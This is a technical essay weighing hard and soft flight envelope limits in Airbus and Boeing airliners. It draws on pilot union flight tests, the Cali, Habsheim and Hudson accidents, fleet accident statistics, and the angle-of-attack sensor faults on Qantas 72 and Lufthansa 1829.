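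The union also argued that a light aircraft can take more than 3.75 g. An A320 that weighs 169,750 pounds at takeoff must withstand a total load of 3.75 times that weight, about 636,600 pounds. If it weighed 130,000 pounds during descent, after burning fuel, it would carry the same total load at 4.9 g. Pulling 4.9 g would shorten the 30-degree pull-out to about 112 meters. Alain Garcia, Airbus's head of engineering, told the union that no engineering analysis supported the 4.9 g figure. The calculation covers only the total load on the aircraft, and some parts get no relief as fuel burns. An engine mount, for example, still supports the same engine, so each extra g adds just as much to its load.

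The 2.5 g limit doesn't restrict a pilot escaping terrain near approach speed, because the wing stalls before reaching 2.5 g. In its 1988 certification conditions for the A320, the FAA set the landing reference speed at 1.23 times the stall speed. The load factor a wing can reach before stalling rises with the square of that ratio, so a pilot who pulls back at the reference speed can get only about 1.5 g, or about 1.6 g if flying five knots faster. The limit restricts a pilot most in fast, steep dives.

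### The union's flight tests

The Air Line Pilots Association also compared hard and soft limits in real aircraft, and published the results in March 1999. Rogers and three colleagues flew a Boeing 777-300 from Seattle, and three of the four then flew an Airbus A330-200 from Toulouse. All four were airline pilots. One had also been a test pilot in the US Air Force, and another a test-pilot instructor there. None was qualified on either type, but the three who flew the A330 had considerable experience on the similar A320.

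The pilots simulated an escape from terrain by descending at 1,500 feet a minute and pulling up at a set height. The aircraft was either set up for landing or had its flaps and landing gear up. In some runs they raised the nose smoothly, aiming for the 3 degrees a second that an industry task force had recommended for conventional aircraft. In others they used the technique that each fly-by-wire design allowed, pulling the stick fully back in the A330 and pulling aggressively in the 777 while watching the pitch-limit marker. They measured how far the aircraft sank below the height where the pull began and how long it stayed below that height.

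| Aircraft and speed | Pull | Pitch rate, degrees per second | Load factor | Height lost | Time below entry height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A330, landing flaps, 145 knots | Smooth | 3.2 | 1.38 g | 82 ft | 7.8 s |
| A330, landing flaps, 145 knots | Full back stick | 6.0 | 1.44 g | 52 ft | 5.3 s |
| A330, flaps up, 250 knots | Smooth | 3.2 | 1.76 g | 68 ft | 5.7 s |
| A330, flaps up, 250 knots | Full back stick | 5.5 | 1.83 g | 40 ft | 3.4 s |
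| 777, landing flaps, 150 knots | Smooth | 4.0 | 1.6 g | 50 ft | 5.7 s |
| 777, landing flaps, 150 knots | Aggressive | 7.6 | 1.7 g | 67 ft | 4.8 s |
| 777, flaps up, 300 knots | Smooth | 3.5 | 1.8 g | 80 ft | 4.7 s |
| 777, flaps up, 300 knots | Aggressive | 6.0 | 2.25 g | 60 ft | 3.1 s |

Some of the union's figures are inconsistent. For the A330 with landing flaps, its table lists losses of 82 and 52 feet, as above, but its plot and text give 75 and 35. For the 777 with flaps up, the aggressive pull was 140 feet higher in the table, and 180 feet higher in the plot, by the time the smooth one had regained its entry height. These discrepancies don't change which technique did better, but they are as large as some of the differences between the two aircraft.

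In the A330, the full pull was better on every measure. When the smooth pull had returned the aircraft to its entry height, the full pull had taken it 115 feet higher with landing flaps and 172 feet higher with flaps up. The pilots also found the full pull easier because they did not have to hold a precise pitch. Before the tests, no US airline followed Airbus's full-back-stick procedure. The tests led United Airlines to change its procedure.

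The 777 results were more mixed. With landing flaps, the aircraft lost more height at first in the aggressive pull, but then climbed faster. In that run the pilot raised the nose to 30 degrees and set off the stick shaker. The aircraft gained 900 feet, slowed to 105 knots and stopped climbing, even at full thrust. At higher load factors, the pilots tended to overshoot the target pitch by two or three degrees.

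The union found no distinct advantage for either design when it compared the maneuvers. When the pilots had to aim for a target, they reached it faster and more consistently in the A330. However, each row of the table is a single run, and the aircraft flew at different weights. With flaps up, they also flew at different speeds, so the 777 and A330 rows are not a fair comparison.

The pilots nevertheless preferred the 777's soft limits. They called this "a subjective judgement", based on the premise that designers may fail to foresee a situation in which a pilot needs everything the aircraft can do. The tests provided no evidence for or against that premise, because no tabulated run exceeded 2.25 g. The union noted that the 777 can produce more than 4 g in some conditions, but the pilots did not explore that range. They had to change the test plan at the last minute because of concerns about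 the aircraft's structure.

A stronger pull would have made little difference in these tests because the descent was shallow, only about 3 degrees with flaps up. By the formula above, leveling off would use about 6 feet of altitude at 2.5 g and a little under 4 feet at 3.75 g. The aircraft actually lost 40 to 80 feet, mainly because the load factor took time to build. The tests therefore favored the technique that got the nose up soonest, and a steep dive would have been a much better test of a higher limit.

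### The missing feet at Cali

An accident a little over three years before the union's report shows how much the other automatic features can matter. On December 20, 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 flew into a mountain while descending toward Cali, Colombia. The official report, Aeronautica Civil of Colombia's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain* (1995), places the impact at about 8,900 feet, near the summit. Simmon (1998) reports that 159 of the 163 people on board died.

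The crew responded to the ground-proximity warning within two seconds by adding thrust and raising the nose. According to the NTSB, the aircraft had climbed 436 feet from its lowest point when it hit the trees, and was still climbing at about 100 feet a second. But earlier in the descent the crew had extended the speedbrakes, wing panels that add drag and reduce lift, and they never retracted them.

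According to *American Airlines Flight 965*, an encyclopedia article, the investigators estimated that retracting the speedbrakes one second into the escape could have put the aircraft 150 feet higher at the point of impact. They could not reproduce the flight in a simulator, so they could not be certain that the aircraft would have cleared the mountain. The Air Line Pilots Association quoted another estimate from the same investigation, that the aircraft could have been 300 feet higher if the pilots had also held the nose exactly at the angle where the stick shaker activates. Holding that angle by hand is difficult because the speed, thrust and control forces keep changing.

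An Airbus would have retracted the speedbrakes automatically, and its computers would have managed the angle of attack while the pilot held the stick fully back. The union accepted that a fly-by-wire aircraft might have made a difference at Cali. The case is a good argument for automatic help in an escape, but a weaker one for denying pilots an override, because a manufacturer could add the same help to an aircraft with soft limits. The union wanted Boeing to add automatic speedbrake retraction to the 777, which lacked it at the time. The FAA's *NTSB Recommendations, American Airlines Flight 965* (2022) records that, after the accident, the US investigators asked the agency to require automatic retraction on newly certified airliners and to evaluate it for existing ones.

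More g would not have helped at Cali. The stick shaker had activated, so the wing was already near its maximum lift, and the last recorded speed was only 187 knots.

### A button for another half g

Rogers also proposed putting a narrower version of the union's override button on the Airbus sidestick. One press would raise the load-factor limit from 2.5 to 3 g, and a second to 3.5 g.

Lauber objected that an extra half g could take a pilot "from an incipient stall right into a stall". This is a good objection to the union's broader button, which would remove every protection. It is less persuasive against a button that raises only the load-factor limit, because the computers could still limit the angle of attack while allowing more g. Such a button would have no effect at low speed.

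Lauber also objected that airlines would have to train pilots to use the button, and that no data existed on which to base the training. An airline pilot may rarely exceed 1.25 g in an entire career. The union's tests did not provide these data, because they stopped short of the range that the button would allow.

Timing would also be a problem. In the 30-degree dive above, the pull-out takes only about six seconds at 2.5 g. A pilot who selected 3.5 g at the start would save about 110 meters of height. A pilot who pulled first, saw that the aircraft would not recover in time, and pressed the button three seconds later would save only about 30 meters. To get most of the benefit, the pilot would have to decide to overstress the aircraft before knowing whether that was necessary. Pilots with a soft limit can simply pull harder, though in a 777 they have no g display to guide them.

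Lauber conceded that Airbus's designers had probably not foreseen every circumstance, but he thought the accident record mattered more, because most fatal accidents involved flight into terrain or loss of control. Airbus's *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023) also cites the accident record, but its list of protected aircraft includes Boeing's 777 and 787, which have soft limits, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of hard limits from that of soft ones. Lauber, too, compared hard limits to anti-skid brakes, and Rogers answered that pilots can switch the anti-skid system off.

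The FAA had already turned down a request to require an override when it was certifying the A320 in 1988. The commenter cited studies showing that pilots wanted one. The agency replied that the limits were broad enough for safe maneuvering and that the computers dropped them after certain failures. In later conditions for an Embraer business jet, the FAA acknowledged that some pilots had become used to having extra g for recovering from upsets and avoiding collisions, but it saw no regulatory or safety reason to prohibit a limiter.

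Manufacturers could also raise the limit without adding a button. In its conditions for such systems, the FAA (2017) did not require a load-factor limiter and set no upper bound on the limit. It asked only that, if a manufacturer sets the limit above the structural design value, the pilot should feel a very obvious resistance in the control before reaching that value. The union had suggested research on a limit that varies with the aircraft's weight, speed and balance. With such a limit, a lightly loaded aircraft in a fast dive could pull more than 2.5 g without the pilot finding a switch, if engineers first did the structural analysis that Garcia said was missing.

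## What hard limits have prevented: Habsheim, the Hudson and the accident record

John Lauber of Airbus thought the accident record was a better guide to hard limits than hypothetical emergencies. In the A320 accidents at Habsheim and on the Hudson, the captain was pulling back on the sidestick under angle-of-attack protection at impact, so flight recorders captured what the protection did. Accidents that a limit prevents leave far less evidence, so for those cases Airbus relies on statistics from the whole jet fleet.

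### Habsheim, 1988

On June 26, 1988, an Air France A320 flew over an air show at Habsheim, a small airfield in eastern France, with 136 people on board. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the aircraft had flown for only 22 hours, and its captain had 138 hours on the type. The local flying club had asked for two passes, which Code7700 describes as a slow one at 100 feet with the landing gear down, then a fast one with everything retracted.

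The aircraft crashed on the first pass, so the crew never made the second. It sank through 100 feet to about 30 feet, slowing down with its engines at idle, with trees ahead beyond the end of the runway. The crew called for full thrust and the captain pulled back, but the aircraft flew into the trees and burned. Three passengers died. The French government's reply to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 1219* put the number of people injured at 32.

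Alpha-floor, which normally adds full thrust at a high angle of attack, did not activate. The crew had inhibited it because it would have interfered with the slow pass they wanted to fly at a high angle of attack. The A320 also disables the function below 100 feet on landing, where a burst of full thrust could make the aircraft climb as the pilot tries to land, so at 30 feet it would not have worked even if the crew had left it on.

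The limit on angle of attack was still active. With the stick back, the computers kept the wing from stalling while the engines accelerated from idle, which takes a jet engine several seconds. The aircraft was still under control, with its wings level, when it went into the trees.

The commission of inquiry, whose findings Aviation Safety Network gives in English, blamed a combination of four conditions: the aircraft was lower than the obstacles around it, it was slow and still slowing toward its maximum angle of attack, its engines were at idle, and the crew applied go-around power late. It added that if the crew had not meant to go below 100 feet, they may not have taken proper account of what they could see and hear about their height.

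The captain, Michel Asseline, disputed this. He said that the instruments had shown a greater height and that the engines had responded slowly, and he questioned whether the flight-recorder data were authentic. A French court nevertheless convicted him of involuntary manslaughter. The altimeter and engines are not part of the envelope protection, so even if Asseline was right about both, the limit on angle of attack would not be to blame.

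Some critics blame the limit, arguing that the aircraft would have cleared the trees if the computers had let the captain raise the nose further. The argument has some basis, because alpha-max is normally a little below the angle at which the wing produces the most lift. If the unused lift was 5% of the aircraft's weight, the extra 0.05 g would have raised the aircraft by ½ × 0.05 × *g* × *t*², or about 7 feet after three seconds and 20 feet after five, before subtracting the effect of extra drag. To gain that height, the captain would have had to find the angle of maximum lift by hand and hold it exactly, a few feet above the trees. Pulling slightly too far would have stalled the wing. If the crew had kept to the planned 100 feet, the aircraft would have been 70 feet higher.

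The limit therefore more likely prevented a stall than caused the crash, although nobody can know how hard the captain would have pulled in an aircraft without it. It may have contributed indirectly, because it made flying passengers slowly past a crowd at close to the maximum angle of attack seem reasonable, even though it could not keep the aircraft clear of trees. In an older airliner, the same stunt would have been obviously reckless.

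### The Hudson, 2009

On January 15, 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed the A320 on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. All 155 people on board survived, five with serious injuries.

Losing both engines can take an Airbus out of normal law. This aircraft stayed in it, partly because the captain soon started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that drives a third generator. The engines also kept turning fast enough for all three hydraulic systems to work. The aircraft therefore kept its protections until it reached the water.

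The aircraft also needed its flight protections because it was flying too slowly. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), it was at or slightly below VLS, the lowest speed that pilots can select on the automatic systems, for most of the descent, and 15 to 19 knots below it in the last 200 feet. The captain believed the speed was safely above VLS. The investigators attributed the low speed partly to stress and workload.

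The crew never heard the A320's spoken low-speed warning because ground-proximity alerts take priority over it, and 15 of those alerts sounded between 300 feet and touchdown. The sidestick gave no warning either. On a Boeing 777, the column would have grown heavier and started to shake, so this crew would probably have known more about their speed in an aircraft with soft limits.

The aircraft was in alpha-protection mode from 150 feet. Below 100 feet, the captain gradually pulled the sidestick back, reaching the stop two seconds before touchdown.

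| | Accident flight | Values used for ditching certification |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 125 knots | 118 knots |
| Pitch | 9.5° | 11° |
| Flight path | 3.4° down | 0.5° to 1° down |
| Descent rate | 12.5 feet per second | 3.5 feet per second |
| Angle of attack | 13° to 14° | not given |

The computers would have allowed up to 17.5 degrees in that configuration, so the aircraft hit the water with about 3.5 degrees unused, although the captain was commanding the maximum. An NTSB performance study, quoted in the forum thread *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, traced this to a feedback term in the control law that damps the phugoid, a slow oscillation in which an aircraft repeatedly trades height for speed and back. The damping is useful at altitude, where a pilot may hold the stick back for a long time, but near the water it weakened the response to the captain's last pull. The nose rose from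 9.5 to 11 degrees and then sank back to 9.5 with the stick still fully back.

The Hudson ditching is evidence both for and against hard limits. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214* concludes that the protection "inhibited the flare", the nose-up movement that slows the descent before touchdown. The NTSB wrote that it let the captain pull the sidestick fully back without risking a stall. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sullenberger's jet praised, too* (2009) reported that witnesses at the board's hearing praised the aircraft's performance as a key factor in everyone's survival.

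A rough calculation suggests how much difference the damping made. If VLS is 1.23 times the stall speed, as on a normal approach, the A320 would have stalled at about 115 knots. At 125 knots, its wing could produce at most about (125 / 115)², or 1.18 g, and somewhat less at alpha-max. If the captain had been able to use another 0.15 g, increasing evenly over the last two seconds, the descent would have slowed by about 5 feet a second. The aircraft would still have hit the water descending at more than twice the certification rate. Its nose would also have been at 14 degrees or more, well above the 11 degrees that worked best in Airbus's ditching tests, and the tail would have struck first and harder.

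A stall would have done more harm than the damping did. Losing a fifth of the lift for those two seconds would have added about 13 feet a second to the rate of descent, doubling it. A conventional aircraft could easily have stalled with the controls fully back only 10 knots above the stall speed. But a pilot without the protection might not have pulled so far, especially with a stick shaker going off.

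The NTSB attributed the hard landing mostly to low airspeed. A faster aircraft would have stayed out of alpha-protection mode and had more energy for the flare. But good technique did not guarantee a softer landing. When pilots practiced the ditching in an Airbus simulator, 11 of 12 usable attempts ended with the aircraft descending at an angle of 1.5 to 3.6 degrees. Only an Airbus test pilot did better, by approaching fast, leveling off a few feet above the water and letting the speed fall.

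The investigators recommended that airlines teach pilots about the damping, because Airbus's training did not mention that the computers might weaken a nose-up command in this mode. A pilot who knew this would have a stronger reason to keep the speed up. The investigators did not ask Airbus to remove the damping or add an override.

### Airbus's 91 percent

Airbus makes a much broader claim for envelope protection in *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, published in February 2026. The report divides jets into four generations. The third, from 1980, has electronic displays and computerized navigation, and the fourth, from 1988, has fly-by-wire controls with envelope protection. Airbus calculates that the fourth generation's rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91% lower than the third's, and attributes this partly to envelope protection. By the end of 2025, fourth-generation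 aircraft had made more than 293 million flights.

The difference is large, but like Airbus's 2023 figures, it mixes hard limits with soft ones. The fourth generation includes the Boeing 777 and 787, as well as Embraer's simpler E-Jets. Airbus aircraft made 79% of the generation's flights in 2025, so the average mostly reflects hard limits, but any success of the 777 and 787 also counts toward the 91%.

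The comparison also mixes the effect of protection with the effects of everything else that changed. The 91% comes from averages over each generation's whole life, and the third generation's life includes most of the 1980s, when crew training and terrain warnings were worse. Older aircraft also tend to move to cargo companies and to airlines with fewer resources. This matters because accident rates vary far more between regions than between aircraft types. In Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), operators in western and central Africa lost 11.63 aircraft per million departures between 2016 and 2025, while those in North and Central America and the Caribbean lost 0.19. If a type made 1% of its flights in western and central Africa at that region's rate, those flights alone would add about 0.12 losses per million departures to its worldwide rate.

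In a 2022 talk for the Flight Test Safety Committee, a former Airbus test pilot compared the fatal accident rates of Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft and its older wide-bodies, the A300 and A310. Up to about 2010, the fly-by-wire rate fell steeply while the older aircraft's rate stayed roughly flat. The comparison avoids differences between manufacturers, but the older fleet was shrinking and aging as the newer one grew. The protections alone cannot explain the fall, because the fly-by-wire aircraft had the same protections at the start of that period, when their rate was high, as at the end.

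Airbus also counts only revenue flights, and three of the accidents most relevant to its protections happened on other kinds of flight. Accident databases list Habsheim as a demonstration flight. The A320 that stalled off Perpignan in 2008 was on an acceptance flight. In 1994, an A330 on a test flight stalled just after takeoff from Toulouse, with one engine deliberately at idle. Its autopilot had begun leveling off, and Airbus had not realized that the aircraft had no angle-of-attack protection in that mode. Leaving such flights out of an airline safety rate is reasonable because they rarely carry passengers, but it excludes the flights on which crews most often approach the limits on purpose.

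### Where the 737 MAX crashes count

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017, but Airbus places it in the third generation with earlier 737s because it lacks fly-by-wire envelope protection. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after their MCAS software repeatedly pushed the nose down. If Airbus counts these as loss-of-control accidents, they raise the third generation's loss-of-control rate and make the case for automatic protection look stronger, even though an automatic system caused both crashes.

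Airbus does not state which category it used. Its definition of loss of control excludes accidents primarily due to the failure of a system or component, which it defines to include design-related failures. On that reading, neither crash should count as loss of control.

Boeing's tables show that an industry and government safety team put the two crashes in different categories. The only fatal accident listed for eastern and southern Africa in the decade is under system failure, and its 157 deaths identify it as Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The Asia-Pacific table lists no fatal accidents under system failure and two under loss of control, so the Lion Air crash must be one of those two.

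The same tables list two fatal loss-of-control accidents for the Middle East. The casualty figures indicate that one of them was Emirates Flight 521, a fourth-generation Boeing 777 that sank back onto the runway at Dubai in 2016 when its crew tried to abandon a landing. Everyone on board survived, but a firefighter died. Airbus reports no fatal loss-of-control accidents in the fourth generation over the same decade, so it must have classified this one differently or left it out.

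Boeing's tables list only six fatal loss-of-control accidents worldwide in those ten years, so reclassifying one changes the total by a sixth. This would not eliminate a 91% difference, but it could easily change the result of a comparison between the makers.

### Hull losses by type

Boeing also publishes the hull-loss rate for each aircraft type. A hull loss is an accident, whatever the cause, that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond economic repair.

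| Type | Stall protection | Hull losses | Per million departures | Per million, with deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A320 family, before the neo | Hard | 32 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 737-600 to -900 | No fly-by-wire protection | 23 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| A320neo family | Hard | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 737 MAX | No fly-by-wire protection | 2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| A330 | Hard | 6 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 777 | Soft | 4 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
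| 787 | Soft | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows are the most useful comparison because these aircraft are similar in size, fly similar routes and have each made well over 100 million flights. Their rates are practically the same, so there is no sign here that hard limits make an airliner much safer overall.

The figures do not refute Airbus's narrower claim, however, because loss of control causes only a small share of hull losses. Airbus attributes 37% of hull losses in the last 20 years to aircraft leaving the runway and at most 14% to loss of control. A limit that prevented every loss-of-control accident would lower a rate of 0.16 by only about 0.02. Chance alone could hide a change that small, because with 32 and 23 accidents, the 95% ranges for the two underlying rates are roughly 0.12 to 0.24 and 0.10 to 0.24.

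The A320 also entered service in 1988, nearly ten years before this version of the 737, so its total includes more years when flying was less safe. Boeing counts demonstration flights, so Habsheim is probably one of the 32.

Accident rates differ widely among the newer aircraft, but they are based on far fewer accidents. The A320neo has had one loss, so a second would double its rate. The 787's rate is zero because both manufacturers exclude accidents until investigators establish the cause. They therefore leave out the Air India 787 crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people.

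Boeing's figures for the 777 are inconsistent. Four losses at 0.36 per million departures imply about 11 million departures, but two fatal losses at 0.12 per million imply about 17 million. Boeing gives the same two rates for the A330, where they fit the accident counts, so it may have repeated the A330's rates for the 777 by mistake.

### Too few flights to compare hard and soft

Even an accident-free record would prove little about soft limits, because the aircraft that have them have not flown enough. If accidents happen independently at an average rate λ per flight, the chance of none in *N* flights is e^(−λ*N*), which falls to 5% when λ*N* is about 3. Statisticians therefore use a "rule of three": after *N* flights without an accident, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 3/*N*.

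If Airbus is right that no fourth-generation aircraft had a fatal loss-of-control accident in the last decade, then the 777 and 787 had none. The 777 has made 11 to 17 million flights in total, and the 787 about 5 million. Even if all of those flights had taken place in that decade, the upper bound on the two types' combined accident rate would be 0.14 to 0.19 per million flights (3/22 to 3/16). The third generation's actual rate over the decade was 0.06, and at that rate the two Boeings would still have had at least a one-in-four chance of having no such accidents. Counting the Emirates accident would raise the numerator from 3 to about 4.7 and the bound to between 0.22 and 0.30.

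Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft make far more flights than the 777 and 787. If they made 100 million flights in the decade without such an accident, the upper bound on their rate is 0.03 per million flights, half the third generation's rate. That is reasonable evidence that they lose control less often than older designs. To reach the same bound, the 777 and 787 would need about five times as many flights as they have made in three decades. The ten-year window also helps Airbus, because it starts just after two of its fly-by-wire aircraft stalled into the sea, in 2009 and 2014, killing everyone on board.

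Research on the manufacturers is also inconclusive. Wild (2024) cites an earlier study in which both Boeing and Airbus aircraft had significantly fewer accidents involving human error than expected.

### Counting accidents that did not happen

Airlines could count how often the protections activate, because aircraft record it, but they can't count the accidents prevented. That number is the number of activations multiplied by the chance that each would otherwise have ended in a crash, and nobody can observe that chance. Suppose a protection activates 10 times per million flights. If one in 100 of those activations would otherwise have ended in a crash, the protection prevents 0.1 accidents per million flights, more than the third generation's recent rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents. If one in 1,000 would have, it prevents 0.01 per million flights, which would be almost impossible to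 detect in fleet statistics.

Flight protections sometimes activate without preventing an accident. In 2000, turbulence over the Atlantic triggered an A340's protection, and the aircraft climbed toward another plane. In other cases, an experienced pilot would have lowered the nose a second later anyway.

Pilots may also fly differently because they know the limit is there. This probably made the Habsheim flight more dangerous. Trusting the limit can instead help a pilot clear a ridge, but that flight may never appear in stall statistics.

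Flight tests avoid some of these problems, because engineers can repeat a maneuver and see whether the limit holds. Airbus tests its protections with simulated escapes from terrain, hard turns at the maximum angle of attack, and artificial ice on the wings. But test pilots can only try maneuvers that somebody has thought of. In the same 2022 talk, the former Airbus pilot recalled that a regulator's pilot had once slowed an aircraft quickly and then pulled the stick fully back just as the protection engaged, which Airbus had not planned for. The protection worked, but the engineers had to adjust it.

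Another approach would be to compare flights of the same aircraft with and without the limit, since an Airbus in alternate law can stall. This comparison would also be biased, because the computers remove the limit when something has already failed. Crews flying without it therefore have other problems to deal with as well.

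## When the computers had wrong data: Qantas 72, Lufthansa 1829 and Malaysia Airlines 124

The Airbus limit on angle of attack depends on three small vanes on the fuselage that turn with the airflow. If the computers receive false angles, they can push the nose down in an aircraft that is flying normally, and a pilot who pulls back may not be able to stop them. This happened to a Qantas A330 in 2008 and to a Lufthansa A321 in 2014. In 2005, a different kind of false data made a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 climb until its stall warning went off.

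### Two spikes on Qantas 72

On October 7, 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. The aircraft, an A330, had three air data inertial reference units, which work out speed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack and send them to the other computers. At 12:40 p.m. the first unit began sending occasional false values, or spikes, and marked many of them as valid. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), concludes that the unit was probably attaching the label of one quantity to the value of another.

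The autopilot disconnected two seconds later. The captain flew by hand while stall and overspeed warnings sounded, although the aircraft was near neither condition. The nose dropped two minutes after the first spikes.

The flight control computers had a filter for bad angle-of-attack data, which worked in three steps:

1. They compared the three angles 25 times a second. If one differed from the middle value by more than a set amount for over a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
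2. To control the aircraft, they used the average of angles 1 and 2. If either of these strayed too far from the middle value, they ignored both for 1.2 seconds and used the last good average.
3. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the next average without comparing it with anything.

The first spike was too short for the computers to reject the unit, but it started the 1.2-second wait. A second spike was present when the wait ended. The first unit was then reporting 50.6 degrees, while the second was reporting 2.3 degrees, which was about right, so the computers accepted an average of 26 degrees. The computers also limited how fast this average could change. This limit did not apply to the first value after the wait, but it applied to later values, so it slowed the return to the correct angle.

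The stall protection then added 4 degrees of nose-down elevator, and a function that counters the A330's tendency to pitch up at high Mach numbers and high angles of attack added another 6. A larger error would have done less harm. A spike of 58 degrees would have pushed the average angle of attack above 30 degrees, which would have put the aircraft into alternate law and switched off the stall protection.

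The captain immediately pulled back on the stick, but it had no effect on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds. The nose reached 8.4 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft lost 690 feet. Less than three minutes later, the aircraft pitched down again. This time the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds, but the pitch-down was gentler, partly because the computers switched to alternate law while it was happening.

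At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. More than 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened. The load factor reached −0.8 g near the middle of the aircraft and was probably beyond −1.2 g at the back. At a steady −0.8 g, an unbelted passenger would travel a meter toward the ceiling in about half a second. An override button would therefore not have helped most of the injured, however quickly the captain pressed it.

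The crew could have prevented the first pitch-down by switching off the air data half of the faulty unit during the two minutes of warnings. But their screen showed a fault only in the other half, and the ATSB thought it unreasonable to expect them to guess. When another Qantas A330 developed the same fault that December, its crew had a new procedure from Airbus and switched off the air data in 28 seconds.

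This was the only such pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s up to the end of 2009. The investigators calculated a rate of less than 3.6 in 100 million per flight hour. Certification guidance allowed up to 1 in 10 million for a failure that is "hazardous" but not "catastrophic", so the aircraft met the standard. But a single event is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in a billion to 2 in 10 million, and the upper end is twice the limit.

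The investigators considered a worse outcome very unlikely. Below 500 feet, the stall protection waits two seconds before acting, and the computers would reject the unit before a spike lasted that long. In simulations just above that height, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing.

### A repair that created the flaw

Airbus originally gave the A330 and A340 the same angle-of-attack algorithm as the A320. On a test flight in December 1991, two sensors on one side of an A340 were briefly wrong, and the computers rejected the correct one on the other side. Sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right of the fuselage, so a sideslip can cause the same error in both. Airbus rewrote the algorithm to use the average of one sensor from each side, and added the 1.2-second wait. It chose 1.2 seconds because that was the longest the aircraft could safely rely on an old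 value during a maneuver.

Airbus's safety assessment had anticipated the result, a pitch-down command "that cannot be counteracted by the crew". But its engineers found only one possible cause, two data units sending wrong angles at the same time, and calculated its probability at less than one in a billion per flight hour. They had considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the algorithm could handle them.

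Redundant computers did not catch the mistake either. Each flight control computer has two channels that check each other, and separate teams wrote their software, but both teams worked from the same specification. The channels sampled the data at slightly different times, so they detected a mismatch during the first pitch-down, and the first computer stopped controlling the elevators. The second computer took over with the same algorithm and commanded the second pitch-down.

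The faulty data unit had produced similar symptoms on the same aircraft in 2006, for about 30 minutes, without affecting the flight path. Technicians tested the unit on the ground, found nothing wrong and returned the aircraft to service.

Airbus removed the 1.2-second wait from the new algorithm. The computers now also detect repeated jumps in the angle a unit sends and reject that unit, according to the ATSB's notice on the flaw (2011). Qantas's A330s had an interim version by November 2009, and regulators had certified new software for all but one A330 and A340 model by the end of 2011.

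### How Lufthansa 1829 lost its good sensor

On November 5, 2014, Lufthansa Flight 1829, an A321 with 109 people on board, took off from Bilbao in rain. About eight minutes later, at 19,500 feet and −35 °C, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in position at an angle of about 4.5 degrees, according to an interim report from Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU (2015).

That reading was harmless at first. But a wing stalls at a smaller angle as Mach number rises, so Airbus's computers lower both alpha-protection and alpha-max to match. At Mach 0.675, alpha-protection had fallen to 4.2 degrees and alpha-max to 5.8. The frozen sensors therefore indicated that the aircraft was already inside the protected range.

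The pilots saw the alpha-protection marker rising unusually fast on the speed scale, as if the aircraft were too slow. The co-pilot reduced the rate of climb to let the aircraft accelerate. This is a sensible response to low speed, but here acceleration lowered the protection's threshold further and made the problem worse. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot near 31,000 feet, the protection took over and the nose went down.

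The stick now commanded an angle of attack, and the computers lowered the nose to bring the measured angle down to alpha-protection. The sensors were stuck, so the measured angle never changed and the nose kept dropping. The co-pilot pulled the stick back as far as three-quarters of its travel over 15 seconds, but the aircraft still reached a descent rate of 4,000 feet a minute.

The commander then took over and pulled the stick fully back. This raised the commanded angle above the frozen reading, and the nose came up. The aircraft leveled off at 27,000 feet after losing about 4,000 feet, but the commander had to keep the stick about two-thirds of the way back to hold it there. If the aircraft had flown faster, alpha-max could have fallen below 4.5 degrees too. Airbus later warned operators that in such a case even full back stick might not stop the nose from dropping.

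About a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the computers rejected the data unit connected to sensor 3, the working sensor, because its angle differed too much from the other two. The fault messages also referred to sensor 3, so technicians on the ground, who were exchanging text messages with the crew, first suggested switching off its data unit. The crew did so, but nothing changed.

The technicians then rechecked the readings and suspected that sensors 1 and 2 were frozen. About 55 minutes after the descent began, the crew switched off the second data unit. The computers had already rejected the third, so they dropped into alternate law, which has no hard limit on angle of attack. The commander no longer had to pull, and the autopilot and automatic trim worked again. The aircraft landed safely with nobody injured.

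The crew had good evidence that the protection was wrong, because they had checked the airspeed by comparing the aircraft's pitch and engine power with values in their handbook. But they had no quick way to act on it, and a button that removed the limits would have ended the problem in seconds.

On December 8, Airbus told A320-family operators that crews in this situation should switch off two of the three data units, which puts the aircraft into alternate law. EASA made the procedure mandatory the next day, and A330 and A340 crews received a similar one. EASA's *EAD 2012-0264-E* (2012) had already given A320-family crews a similar procedure for blocked sensors, but the Lufthansa crew had found no matching procedure in their handbook.

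The procedure is effectively an override. Airbus and EASA accepted that pilots sometimes need to disable a hard limit, although pilots do this by cutting off data to the computers and need to know which symptoms call for it. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015) also ordered airlines to replace angle-of-attack sensors across the A320 family.

### Why the majority can be wrong

Voting among sensors, which reactor trip systems also use, works well if the sensors fail independently. If each of three sensors has a probability *q* of failing on a flight, the probability that at least two fail is about 3*q*². If *q* were 1 in 100,000, for example, that probability would be about 3 in 10 billion.

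Now suppose that 1% of a sensor's failures have a cause, such as ice, that also disables its neighbor. The probability of losing two sensors becomes about 0.01 × *q*, or 1 in 10 million, more than 300 times higher. Making each sensor ten times as reliable would make independent double failures 100 times rarer, but shared ones only ten times rarer.

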